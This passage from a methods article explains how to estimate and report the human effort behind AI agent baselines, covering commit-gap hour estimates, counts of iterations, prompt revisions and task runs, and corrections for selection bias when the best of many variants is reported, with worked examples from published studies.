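Suppose an engineer commits at 9:00, 9:40, 11:10, 16:00 and 16:30, leaving gaps of 40, 90, 290 and 30 minutes. With a threshold of 120 minutes, the 290-minute gap splits the day into two sessions, and the other three gaps add up to 160 minutes. Adding an allowance of 120 minutes per session brings the total to 400 minutes (6 h 40 min), while an allowance of 30 minutes brings it to 220 minutes (3 h 40 min). The two estimates differ by three hours, and the timestamps provide no basis for choosing between them.

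The threshold matters too, though not always in the expected direction.

| Threshold | 30-minute allowance | 120-minute allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 h 40 min | 7 h 10 min |
| 120 minutes | 3 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 300 minutes | 8 h 00 min | 9 h 30 min |

With the long allowance, lowering the threshold from 120 to 60 minutes raises the estimate, even though a stricter threshold should lower it. The 90-minute gap now splits the morning into two sessions, so the method drops those 90 minutes and adds another 120 for the extra session. An allowance longer than the threshold will always have this effect, which is a good reason to avoid one.

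The defaults in the available programs are conventions. *git-hours* uses 120 minutes for both the threshold and the allowance, and according to its documentation the result may not be accurate enough for billing. *Git-time* uses a 90-minute threshold and a 25-minute allowance. A third program listed by Ecosyste.ms, *git_time_extractor*, uses three-hour sessions and 30 minutes of initial effort.

A *git-hours* total is hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it. The program's documentation gives two totals for Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites: 9,959 hours for 11,470 commits and 6,417 hours for 9,779 commits. At the present defaults, each additional commit can add at most two hours, so the 1,691 extra commits could add no more than 3,382 hours, but the totals differ by 3,542. They probably come from different settings or versions of the program.

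*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) applies the method to a research project, a version of the Atari games console that coding agents helped to build. At a three-hour threshold, the project's 373 commits fall into 52 sessions totaling 136.8 hours over 29 days. The total rises by more than half, from 106 hours to 162, when the threshold goes from two hours to four. The paper nevertheless calls the split into sessions insensitive to the exact threshold, because the median gap between commits was only about 13 minutes. The 136.8-hour total also appears to include no allowance for each session, and even 30 minutes per session would add 26 hours.

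The paper correctly calls the 137 hours "active time", because the coding agents ran around the clock. Treating them as person-hours could be wrong by a large factor, and there is no way to tell from the commit log how large. An engineer who works with an assistant should at least have it commit under its own name, so that their commits can be separated later.

### How well commits match real work

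*Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) compared commits with chat logs at one company. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the working day inferred from commits began only 15 minutes later than the one in the chat logs. Commit times are therefore a decent guide to when people work. The paper also cautions that a timestamp doesn't show how long someone spent on that commit.

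According to *The standard coder* (2019), the gap between two commits is a very noisy estimate of coding time, since developers also do other things between commits. The paper replaces the fixed threshold with a probabilistic model of each developer, which learns their typical working hours and can discount nights and weekends. This should improve on a fixed threshold for someone with a long commit history, but an engineer who built a baseline in two weeks probably has too few commits to fit the model.

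Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, checked their estimates against developers' own answers, but they used another method. They counted each developer's commits over six months and treated anyone who reached a threshold $\theta$ as full-time. A developer with $a$ commits over $n$ months receives

$$E = n \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{\theta}\right)$$

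person-months. To set $\theta$, they emailed 6,699 developers in six large projects, asked whether they worked full-time and received 1,028 replies. They then chose the value at which the part-timers wrongly classed as full-time came closest in number to the full-timers whom the rule missed.

The resulting thresholds ranged from 12 commits in the cloud-computing project OpenStack to 36 or 37 in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. A full-time developer in one project can produce a third as many commits as one in another, so no single conversion from commits to hours works for all projects.

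Robles and colleagues had no timesheets to compare their estimates with, because open-source projects rarely keep them. Their method relies on errors canceling out over hundreds of people. A full-time OpenStack developer with six commits would get credit for three months' work instead of six, which hardly affects the project's total but would halve the estimate for a scaffold with one author. They warn that the method may not give meaningful results for small projects. Before estimating effort, they had to remove 21,284 commits by automated programs, almost a quarter of all OpenStack commits.

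None of this validates adding up the gaps between commits, and the OpenStack numbers show how badly that method can fail. OpenStack recommends that developers squash their commits, merging the many commits behind a finished change into one. With the *git-hours* defaults, 12 squashed commits add up to at most 24 hours, while six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. An engineer who wants to reconstruct her hours should work from her own unsquashed copy of the history.

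She can also calibrate the method by logging her time. If she logs 5 hours on the day of the five commits, a 120-minute threshold needs a 70-minute allowance to match. One day is weak evidence, but a week or two of logs would give her a defensible allowance for the months she didn't log. The method will still miss any day on which she only read failed runs and committed nothing.

### Recall, and what developers misjudge

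If there are no logs, samples or usable commits, the engineers can only estimate their hours from memory. Nobody can check such an estimate afterwards, and the people who give it often have a stake in the answer. If they also built an automated system, it looks better when the baseline took a long time to build.

The best-known warning about developers' estimates is a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues at METR. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The team paid the developers $150 an hour and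 collected data on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Before starting work, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. It had in fact lengthened them by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting that tasks would take 39% less time and machine learning researchers 38% less.

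Developers in the trial misjudged how long the same work would have taken under other conditions. People sometimes cite the result as proof that developers can't tell how long they work, but the 19% itself comes from times that the developers reported task by task, which the screen recordings broadly support. Their forecasts of task length were also informative, correlating with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The trial is therefore direct evidence against claims like "the scaffold took us 5 hours and would have taken 15 without an assistant", but only indirect evidence against recalled hours.

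METR's follow-up started in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Pay had also dropped to $50 an hour.

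METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers early that year and found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times. The median self-reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also reviewed seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

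These results don't provide a reliable way to convert hours worked with an assistant into hours worked without one. Five assisted hours would equal 4.2 unassisted hours according to the 2025 trial, and 15 according to the median survey answer. The tools have improved since the trial, so five assisted hours probably now equal more than five unassisted hours for many people, but nobody knows how many more for work on scaffolds. Recording hours, runs and tokens in separate entries avoids having to guess.

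### Why calendar time is not effort

Papers that mention effort at all sometimes give a number of weeks. Kumar and colleagues, for example, give "approximately six weeks" for their 19 tasks. If all nine authors worked 40-hour weeks on nothing else, the total would be

$$\frac{9 \times 6 \times 40}{19} = \frac{2{,}160}{19} \approx 114 \text{ person-hours per task}$$

That is an upper bound, because the same six weeks also covered other work. The actual figure is unknown, but if tuning took a quarter of that time, each task got about 28 hours. The upper bound also depends on the assumed length of the working week, and would be about 171 hours with a 60-hour week.

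The work may also have been spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Working 40-hour weeks, an author with one benchmark had at most 240 hours for it, while an author with three had at most 80 hours for each on average. The authors also tried different tools, prompts and agent loops on the same tasks, so even an exact total for a task wouldn't show how long the workflow in the results table took to build.

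The error can be much larger for a lone engineer. "Two months" may mean 300 hours or eight Friday afternoons. The calendar period is still worth reporting alongside the hours because it shows which models and published techniques were available.

### Reporting a range and the engineers' experience

Most totals will mix methods. Suppose the engineer logged her 8.5 hours on the bug-fixing agent, but she had set up its framework on an earlier day without a log, making the five commits from the example above. Those commits give an estimate of 3 h 40 min to 6 h 40 min, so the total is 12 to 15 person-hours. She should add that 8.5 of those hours come from a log and the rest from commits, with a 120-minute threshold and an allowance of 30 to 120 minutes.

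This range reflects two choices of allowance and isn't a confidence interval. The true total could exceed 15 hours if some work left no commits. The range is still more useful than "about two days" or a falsely precise 13.7 hours. If its low and high ends would lead a reader to different conclusions about the baseline, the paper should point that out.

A rough statement of hours is still better than none. When METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks with a basic scaffold, it reported spending "a few hours" on the agent's instructions, mainly those about testing and version control, and making no substantial effort to get the best out of the scaffold. Readers can tell from this that the baseline was lightly tuned, and which parts received the most work. METR didn't say how many people shared those hours, and it isn't clear whether they include any of the team's work building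 and testing a development environment for each task.

An expert can do in an hour what takes a beginner several, so the report should describe who did the work. METR's survey is a good model because it had separate questions about experience with programming, AI tools for programming and AI agents. Its respondents averaged 12 years, 19 months and 7 months, respectively. Someone can be a veteran programmer but new to building agents, which a description like "experienced engineers" would hide.

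Engineers who build a baseline should also state whether they had worked on the benchmark before. Somebody who already knows which tasks fail, and why, may need only an hour for a change that would take a newcomer a week to find. Time spent on that earlier work doesn't belong in the hours for the new scaffold, but engineers without that experience might not reach the same score in the same number of hours.

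## Counting development-set iterations and prompt revisions

Counts of iterations and prompt revisions show how many times an engineer changed and tested her scaffold, which an hour count doesn't. This works only if everyone counts the same events.

### What makes a new iteration

An iteration ends when the engineer has a score and decides what to do next. If she scores several changes together, they count as one iteration because she gets only one result to act on. If she scores several versions side by side before making a single decision, they also count as one iteration, although each is a separate variant. The first version counts as a variant, but scoring it does not count as an iteration because that score is the starting point.

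The table applies these rules to a development set of 40 tasks. A task run is one attempt by the agent at one task.

| Event | Iterations | Variants | Prompt revisions | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt, score it, keep it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Reword the prompt and add a tool, score both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Save two wordings and run neither | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score five new retry limits, keep the best | 1 | 5 | 0 | 200 |
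| Change a tool, score it on 8 tasks, carry on | 1 (partial) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Run one task to see whether new code crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score the unchanged scaffold again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Partial runs are the reason to report task runs at all. An iteration on 8 tasks and an iteration on 40 both count as one, but the second costs five times as much and gives a much more reliable score. If the engineer scores version $j$ on $n_j$ tasks and runs each task $r_j$ times, her total is

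$$N = \sum_j n_j r_j$$

and dividing $N$ by the size of the development set gives the number of full passes. The engineer with the bug-fixing agent scored four versions on 40 tasks, which makes 160 task runs. Suppose she had also tried an early search tool on 8 tasks and rerun the 22-task version twice. She would then have four iterations, 248 task runs and 6.2 full passes.

Authors should report the raw number of task runs even if they prefer another unit. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) describes an automated search that scored 19 configurations of a coding scaffold on 8 tasks each, for a total of 152 task runs, or 1.7 passes through the paper's 89 tasks. The paper counts this search as 9.8 "full-suite-equivalent" units, so the unit must measure something other than the number of tasks, presumably cost.

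Scores from partial runs can also mislead. In the same search, the scaffold with every addition switched off passed none of the 8 tasks, though it had passed 15 of the full 89. A random choice of 8 tasks would miss all 15 about one time in five. Engineers often choose the tasks for a partial run because the agent failed them last time. The score on those tasks can only stay the same or rise, so engineers can't tell from the run whether a change has broken something that used to work. A change that looks good on a partial run therefore needs a full run before the engineer keeps it.

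### Reruns of an unchanged scaffold

A rerun adds only to the count of task runs. The engineer should average its score with the earlier ones. If she reruns a scaffold until it does well and records only the best result, the reported score goes up even though the agent is no better.

Reruns are worthwhile because single scores are noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass was picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove sampling randomness.

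If single passes over 500 tasks each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, so an apparent gain of 2 points is weak evidence of improvement. If individual task results varied as much on a smaller development set, one pass over 40 tasks would have a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{500/40} \approx 5.3$ points, or about two tasks. The engineer who reverted her higher retry limit because the agent passed 21 tasks instead of 22 therefore had almost no evidence that the higher limit hurt performance.

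### Prompt revisions from version control and run logs

A model receives tool descriptions, error messages, retry messages and worked examples as well as the main prompt. A saved change to any of this text is a prompt revision.

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, recovered such changes from the Git histories of open-source programs. They took files known to contain prompts, traced every version of each file from the commit that created it, extracted the prompts with a program and compared consecutive versions. After removing duplicates, they had 1,262 prompt changes from 243 projects. The same method works for a single scaffold:

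1. List every file whose text can reach the model.
2. Go through the unsquashed history and, at each commit that touches one of these files, build the full text that the model would receive for one fixed task.
3. Compare each text with the one before it, and count one revision wherever they differ, however many passages changed.
4. Remove copies of the same change that entered the history twice, for example when someone merged two branches.

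The second step builds the full text because developers often split a prompt across several variables and join them only when the program runs, so counting edited strings will count one rewrite several times. Tafreshipour and colleagues found many such fragments in their initial collection of prompts. The fixed task also needs to trigger the error and retry messages, or changes to those will go unnoticed.

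Commit messages are a poor substitute for comparing the prompt texts. In the same study, commit messages documented only 21.9% of prompt changes. This figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to find the relevant messages, but an engineer who searched her commit messages for the word "prompt" would probably miss most of her revisions.

Git also misses every version that nobody committed. An engineer who tunes a prompt in a notebook can score 20 wordings between two commits. A run log can fill this gap if it stores the scaffold along with the score. *MoMHa* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that balance accuracy, safety and token use, saves four things at every evaluation:

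- a copy of the scaffold's source code
- the score on each task
- a record of every model call
- the model's name, the time and the earlier version from which the new one came

An engineer can have her scoring program save the same four items. She can then count distinct copies of the source code to get the number of variants, identify reruns from repeated copies, and count individual scores to get the number of task runs. She still needs Git to find wordings that she saved but never ran. To count all revisions, she can sort the texts from both sources by time and count the changes.

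### A person's iteration and a search program's

Papers on automated design also report iterations, but their iterations usually involve far more task runs. On most benchmarks, Meta Agent Search scored one new agent per cycle on 128 development tasks, so its 30 cycles took at least 3,840 task runs. The three iterations on the bug-fixing agent took 120 task runs. A typical run of *Meta-Harness* scores about 60 scaffolds in 20 iterations, or about three per iteration.

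The number of iterations can also depend on the budget. *HERO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts for program generation, reran Meta-Harness as a comparison and stopped each search after a fixed number of task runs. The searches took between 4 and 11 iterations, depending on the benchmark. Each iteration allowed three candidates, so 11 iterations could produce up to 33 variants, while a person might produce only 11 in the same number of iterations.

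Human and automated designers also learn different amounts from each iteration. Some search programs receive little more than a score. *Meta-Harness* estimates that OPRO, an earlier method that uses past solutions paired with their scores, gets about 2,000 tokens of information from each evaluation. The Meta-Harness search can draw on up to 10 million because it has the full transcripts. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 hours to read that much. A human designer instead reads a dozen failed runs, but she may know the subject and can ask an expert what a task means.

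A designer's access to transcripts can greatly affect accuracy. Meta-Harness ran its search on a text classification problem under three conditions. Median accuracy was 34.6% when the designing agent could see only code and scores, 34.9% when it could also see summaries written by a language model, and 50.0% when it had access to the full transcripts. This is one experiment on one kind of problem, but it is a good reason to report what the designer could see. An engineer who tunes a baseline from scores alone has a worse chance of improving it in each iteration than an automated search that reads every transcript.

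### One expert, one prompt and 20 hours

Few papers document human tuning step by step. The best record of prompt writing is a case study in *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques. The survey's lead author, who had written a widely used guide to prompting, tried to make a language model recognise "entrapment" in posts from an online support forum. Entrapment is the feeling that there is no way out, a warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. The lead author used 121 of them to develop the prompt and kept 100 for the final test.

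The prompt engineer took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. Not all of the steps are iterations, because some involved exploring the data or getting the model to return a label at all. The first model kept giving mental health advice instead of a label, so he switched to GPT-4-32K. The paper describes 17 prompts with scores, and the table shows the first seven. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flagged, precision is the share of its flags that were correct, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

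| Prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ten labelled examples added | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One example of faulty reasoning, a project email, and an instruction to accept only explicit statements | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same without the email | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Email restored, ten labelled examples added | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
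| No examples, email pasted in twice by accident | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Ten examples with reasoning written by the model | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

(The paper's summary of the best result swaps precision and recall.) The next ten prompts all scored lower, between 0.36 and 0.49. He tried using twenty examples instead of ten, adding a second prompt to extract the answer, combining three orderings of the examples, and including three copies of the background text. Removing the accidental second copy of the email lowered F1 to 0.45, as did replacing the names in it with other names. Nobody has a good explanation for either result.

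These scores come from first runs, and Schulhoff and colleagues found that F1 could change by up to 0.04 when they repeated a run. The rise from 0.40 to 0.53 is about three times that, so the work very likely helped. But the two prompts that scored 0.49 may be as good as the one that scored 0.53. The prompts were also scored on slightly different sets of posts, because a post used as an example in a prompt can't also be used to test it. The first prompt ran on all 121 posts, the second on 111 and the third on 101.

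The history also shows a mistake that a count would not. Clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction to accept only explicit statements was wrong. The prompt with the best development score still included that instruction.

For comparison, the team ran DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically, for 16 iterations. According to *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025), the DSPy optimizer the team used assembles sets of worked examples, some of them generated by the model, and keeps the set with the best validation score. The best prompt it produced reached an F1 of 0.548 on the 100 test posts.

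This 0.548 is not comparable with the expert's 0.53, because his score comes from the development posts. Schulhoff and colleagues show his test scores only in a chart, but write that DSPy did much better than his prompts on the test set. If so, his best prompt probably scored well below 0.53 on new posts.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to DSPy. DSPy ran on a newer model, gpt-4-0125-preview, while the expert had switched to GPT-4-32K, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between models. The team also tested two DSPy prompts, one of them slightly edited by hand, and the text does not identify which one scored 0.548. The test was also small. A recall of 0.952 and a precision of 0.385 fit 20 correct flags out of 52, with only 21 true cases in the test set. Missing two more of those cases would have lowered F1 to 0.51.

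The expert and DSPy probably did similar amounts of testing, even though the expert took 47 steps and DSPy ran only 16 iterations. The expert's 17 scored prompts took roughly 1,700 to 2,100 task runs. If DSPy scored one candidate on about 121 posts in each iteration, it used about 1,900 runs, plus the calls that generated its examples. The large difference is in human time, though the paper doesn't report how long anyone spent setting up DSPy.

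One expert's work on one small task is enough to show that 20 hours of skilled, well-documented effort may still leave a prompt that an automatic method can beat, but not how often this happens or what a second expert would have scored. The task used a single classification prompt with no tools, so the result is of little use for estimating how many iterations an agent scaffold needs.

### Four rounds on a coding scaffold

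Sengupta and Wang, of JP Morgan Chase, record human work on a full agent, codex-py, which is a Python version of OpenAI's Codex coding agent. A person paired with an AI agent tuned it in four rounds, A to D, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a small model, gpt-5.4-nano. In each round, the pair chose two to four improvements from published work, added them behind on/off switches, and compared seven configurations.

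With every addition off, the scaffold passed 15 tasks. Round B passed 17, round C 13 and round D 12. (The paper gives no separate full score for round A.) Sengupta and Wang traced the declines to specific causes:

- Round C added a self-check, in which a second model call reviews the agent's answer and can rewrite it. Most of its rewrites turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Others had reported that the technique helped with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, but gpt-5.4-nano was apparently too weak to judge its own work.
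- Round D removed the self-check and added a step that shortens long tool outputs. This step ran before the cache that stores outputs for later use, so the cache kept the shortened versions. When the agent later needed an exact line from a file, it was no longer there.
- Two other additions in round D never worked. One wrote down lessons from failed tasks, but each task ran in a fresh container that had no access to them. The other was meant to predict the agent's next tool call, but nobody had connected it to the program that runs the agent.

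A list of features would include all three of round D's additions, although two of them had no effect. Sengupta and Wang missed this for the whole round because it wasn't visible in the scores, but the logs recorded zero lessons read and zero predictions made. Their search program now runs each new configuration on one task for about four minutes to check that every feature is active before starting a full run. Anyone tuning a scaffold by hand could run the same check.

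The pass counts are weaker evidence than the logs. For $k$ passes in $n$ tasks, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Version | Tasks passed | 95% interval, in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All additions off | 15 | 9.3 to 23.1 |
| Round B | 17 | 10.9 to 25.3 |
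| Round C | 13 | 7.8 to 20.8 |
| Round D | 12 | 7.0 to 19.7 |

The intervals overlap almost entirely. The gap of two tasks between round B and the starting point is about 0.4 standard errors, well within noise, yet Sengupta and Wang call round B a clean win. The drop of five tasks from round B to round D is about one standard error. They place it at the edge of the noise because they give the 90% interval a half-width of 3 tasks, but the formula gives about 6. They also say the drop was repeatable in independent runs but don't list the scores.

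The Wilson interval is arguably too wide here. It allows for the luck of drawing 89 tasks from a larger pool, but every round ran on the same 89, some of which the agent will pass or fail every time. The fair test is to rerun the same scaffold, and the paper does this twice by accident, in two later configurations whose added features never became active. These reruns of what was in effect the original scaffold passed 15 and 19 tasks. The first run also passed 15, so the unchanged scaffold's results range from 15 to 19, and round B's 17 is in the middle of that range.

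Sengupta and Wang are also arguing for their own method. They present the four rounds as a reason to replace hand-tuning with HARBOR, their search program, and report that the configuration it chose beat round D by five tasks. That configuration passed 17 tasks, the same number as round B. If an engineer had kept her best version, round B, HARBOR's gain over that baseline would have been zero. The five HARBOR configurations they ran on all 89 tasks passed an average of 16.6, which is also hard to distinguish from 15.

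"Four rounds" is a vague measure of the work. If every round ran all seven configurations on all 89 tasks, the pair used 2,492 task runs, while the four scores in the table account for only 356. The paper reports no person-hours and doesn't specify whether the person or the AI agent chose the changes. It reports that one full pass took about two hours and that the team's token allowance covered roughly one pass per working day, which helps explain why the key scores have no reruns.

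### Reading counts with the score history

A baseline that went through many iterations can still be badly tuned. The codex-py pair ended with a lower score than they started with, and the entrapment expert made no progress in his last ten scored prompts. A paper could truthfully describe either result as extensively tuned.

People make even less reliable progress when they can't see a score. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write prompts that made GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Each participant revised the prompt at least four times, seeing the model's ratings after each revision but no accuracy score. Afterwards they rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used these ratings to score every prompt. Accuracy rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy went from 0.542 to 0.553,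 a change of about half a tweet in 50.

He and colleagues call these cycles iterations, but under the definition used here they are prompt revisions, because nobody had a development score. Most participants were new to labelling data, and an experienced engineer might do better. But most of the professional teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also work without a benchmark set. A baseline from such a team may have been revised many times without improving on its first draft.

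The remedy is to publish the scores in order, next to the counts. For the bug-fixing agent, one line is enough: "18, 22, 21 (reverted), 27 of 40 tasks; 3 iterations, 4 prompt revisions, 160 task runs, no reruns." The largest gain came in the last iteration, so the engineer probably stopped too early. The iteration count alone would not show this.

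## Counting failed variants and correcting for selection

Failed variants, such as the bug-fixing agent's version with six retries, are part of the work behind a scaffold. Counting them also shows how many chances the designer had to get a lucky score. Even if none of her changes makes a difference, the best of 20 noisy scores will almost certainly be higher than a typical one.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

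Suppose a designer tries $k$ equally good variants. Each has a true pass rate of $\mu$, and each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, variant $i$ scores $X_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The winner is the variant with the largest $Z_i$, and its expected excess is

$$E\big[\max_i X_i\big] - \mu = c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

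where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The integral weights each value $z$ by the chance that one of the $k$ draws lands there while the other $k-1$ fall below it.

On 100 tasks with a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 points.

| Variants tried | $c_k$ | Excess with independent errors (points) | Excess with correlation 0.5 (points) |
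|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

The last column is usually more realistic because the variants run on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all their scores together, which doesn't change which variant scores highest. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, only a share $1-\rho$ of their variance is specific to each variant, so the excess falls to $c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

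A designer can estimate $\rho$ from her own results. If two variants each pass a share $p$ of the tasks and both pass a share $q$, then

$$\rho = \frac{q - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

For example, two variants that each pass half of 100 tasks and agree on 75 of them have a correlation of 0.5. Results from the codex-py scaffold suggest this value is reasonable. Its rounds B and D passed 17 and 12 of 89 tasks. Sengupta and Wang write that D gained two tasks over B and lost nine. These counts don't quite fit the totals, but they imply that both rounds passed either 8 or 10 of the same tasks. The equivalent formula for unequal pass rates gives a correlation of 0.48 or 0.65.

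Sengupta and Wang's automated search also shows that a best score can come from chance rather than a better configuration. The five configurations it ran on all 89 tasks passed 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 of them. The standard deviation is 2.1, which excludes the luck that all five shared. For five equally good configurations with that average and spread, the expected-maximum formula predicts a best score of $16.6 + 1.16 \times 2.1 \approx 19$. They sensibly call the 19 a lucky draw.

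Variants usually do differ in quality, and then the best score is partly deserved. Let $s = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the noise that differs between variants, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true pass rates. The best score exceeds the average variant's true rate by $c_k\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$, and the part due to luck is

$$c_k\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

If a designer tests 20 variants, and the noise in each score ($s$) and the spread in the variants' true quality ($\tau$) both have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best score will be about 9.3 points above the average, and half of that gap is luck. If she assumes that all the variants were equally good, she will subtract 6.6 points from the best score when she should subtract 4.7. She can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of the variants' scores.

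### Fresh tasks, and who gains without them

A held-out test removes the excess without a formula. The winning variant's luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to fresh tasks, so its expected score there is its true pass rate. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an automated search that used about 20 development tasks in each domain to improve the scaffold. The reported scores came from the remaining 38 to 417 tasks in each domain.

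Held-out tasks protect against selection bias only while the designer makes no choices based on their results. If she tests five finalists on them and reports the best score, that score is again inflated by the excess for $k = 5$. If she has no separate tasks to hold out, she can choose the winner on one half of the development set and report its score on the other half. This removes the selection bias but makes the reported score noisier.

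When both sides of a comparison report development scores, the side that tried more variants has the more inflated score. Suppose a search tries 60 variants and an engineer tries 4, and all 64 are equally good. With 100 tasks, a true success rate of 50%, and a correlation of 0.5 between variants' scores, selection inflates the search's best score by 8.2 points on average and the engineer's by 3.6. The paper would report a gain of 4.6 points for the search when the true gain is zero. If the engineer instead froze her scaffold and reported a held-out score, while the search still reported its development score, the false gain would grow to 8.2 points.

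The error can also favour the hand-built baseline. People sometimes tune a scaffold on a public benchmark for months before a researcher copies its score from the leaderboard. If the researcher then tests an automated scaffold on held-out tasks, the comparison understates what the search achieved.

### Finding variants that nobody reported

A rough count of variants is enough to correct a score, because $c_k$ grows slowly. In the example with 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 variants to 40 adds about one point to the excess. Measuring the engineering effort requires a more accurate count, since 40 variants may well have taken twice as long as 20.

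Designers who didn't keep a count can often reconstruct one from what the project left behind.

| Evidence | What to count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker, a program that stores the settings and score of each run | Distinct versions that have a score | Deleted runs, and runs that bypassed the tracker |
| Numbered result folders | The highest number, including any gaps | Runs that overwrote earlier ones |
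| Abandoned branches in Git | Versions that differ from the finished code | Versions that nobody committed |
| Leftover switches in the code | Features that somebody built and turned off | Different wordings and settings of the same feature |
| Total spending | The most full runs that the money could buy | Cheaper partial runs |

A tracker is the best of these because it links each version to a score. Numbered folders can be nearly as good if the program creates them. Hao and colleagues' search, for instance, saves every version of the scaffold in the next numbered folder, so a missing number would be easy to notice. Branches and switches show only that somebody wrote the code, so the designer should look for evidence that somebody scored it before counting it as a variant.

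The codex-py scaffold has about 35 switches for optional features, but counting them doesn't establish how many variants the team tried. The switches allow some 34 billion combinations, which is too many to be a useful upper limit. The number of switches isn't a firm lower limit either, because the team may not have tested each feature on its own, and two of the features in round D never worked at all. The count also leaves out changes to a feature's settings. In round B, for instance, the team raised two thresholds that control when the scaffold reuses hints from earlier tasks, one from 0.30 to 0.85 and the other from 0.50 to 0.80.

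Spending sets an upper limit on the number of full runs:

$$k_{\max} = \frac{\text{total spending on runs}}{\text{cost of one full run}}$$

Sengupta and Wang used about 1.5 million tokens for each full run on 89 tasks and had an allowance of about 2.2 million tokens per working day. They don't report how many days the tuning took. A project with the same allowance for 20 working days could use 44 million tokens, enough for 29 full runs. If its paper described four variants, it could have left out as many as 25. If unused tokens expired every evening, only one run would fit into each day and the limit would be 20 runs.

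This limit doesn't apply to partial runs, since the same 44 million tokens would be enough for more than 300 runs on 8 tasks each. The limit should be calculated from the variant in the project that used the fewest tokens per full run, or it will be too low. Tokens that a coding assistant used to write the scaffold don't belong in the total, because they weren't used for test runs.

Suppose a project's tracker shows 12 scored variants, but its spending would cover 29. On 100 tasks at 50%, with a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of equally good variants would inflate the score by 5.8 points for 12 variants and 7.2 for 29. The designer should report both counts, and a reader can correct the score fairly well without knowing which count is more accurate. Outsiders rarely see a tracker or an invoice, but they can check public code for branches and switches, and some papers state their total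 cost.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A well-documented case of undisclosed selection involves models rather than scaffolds. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and could choose which one to publish. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

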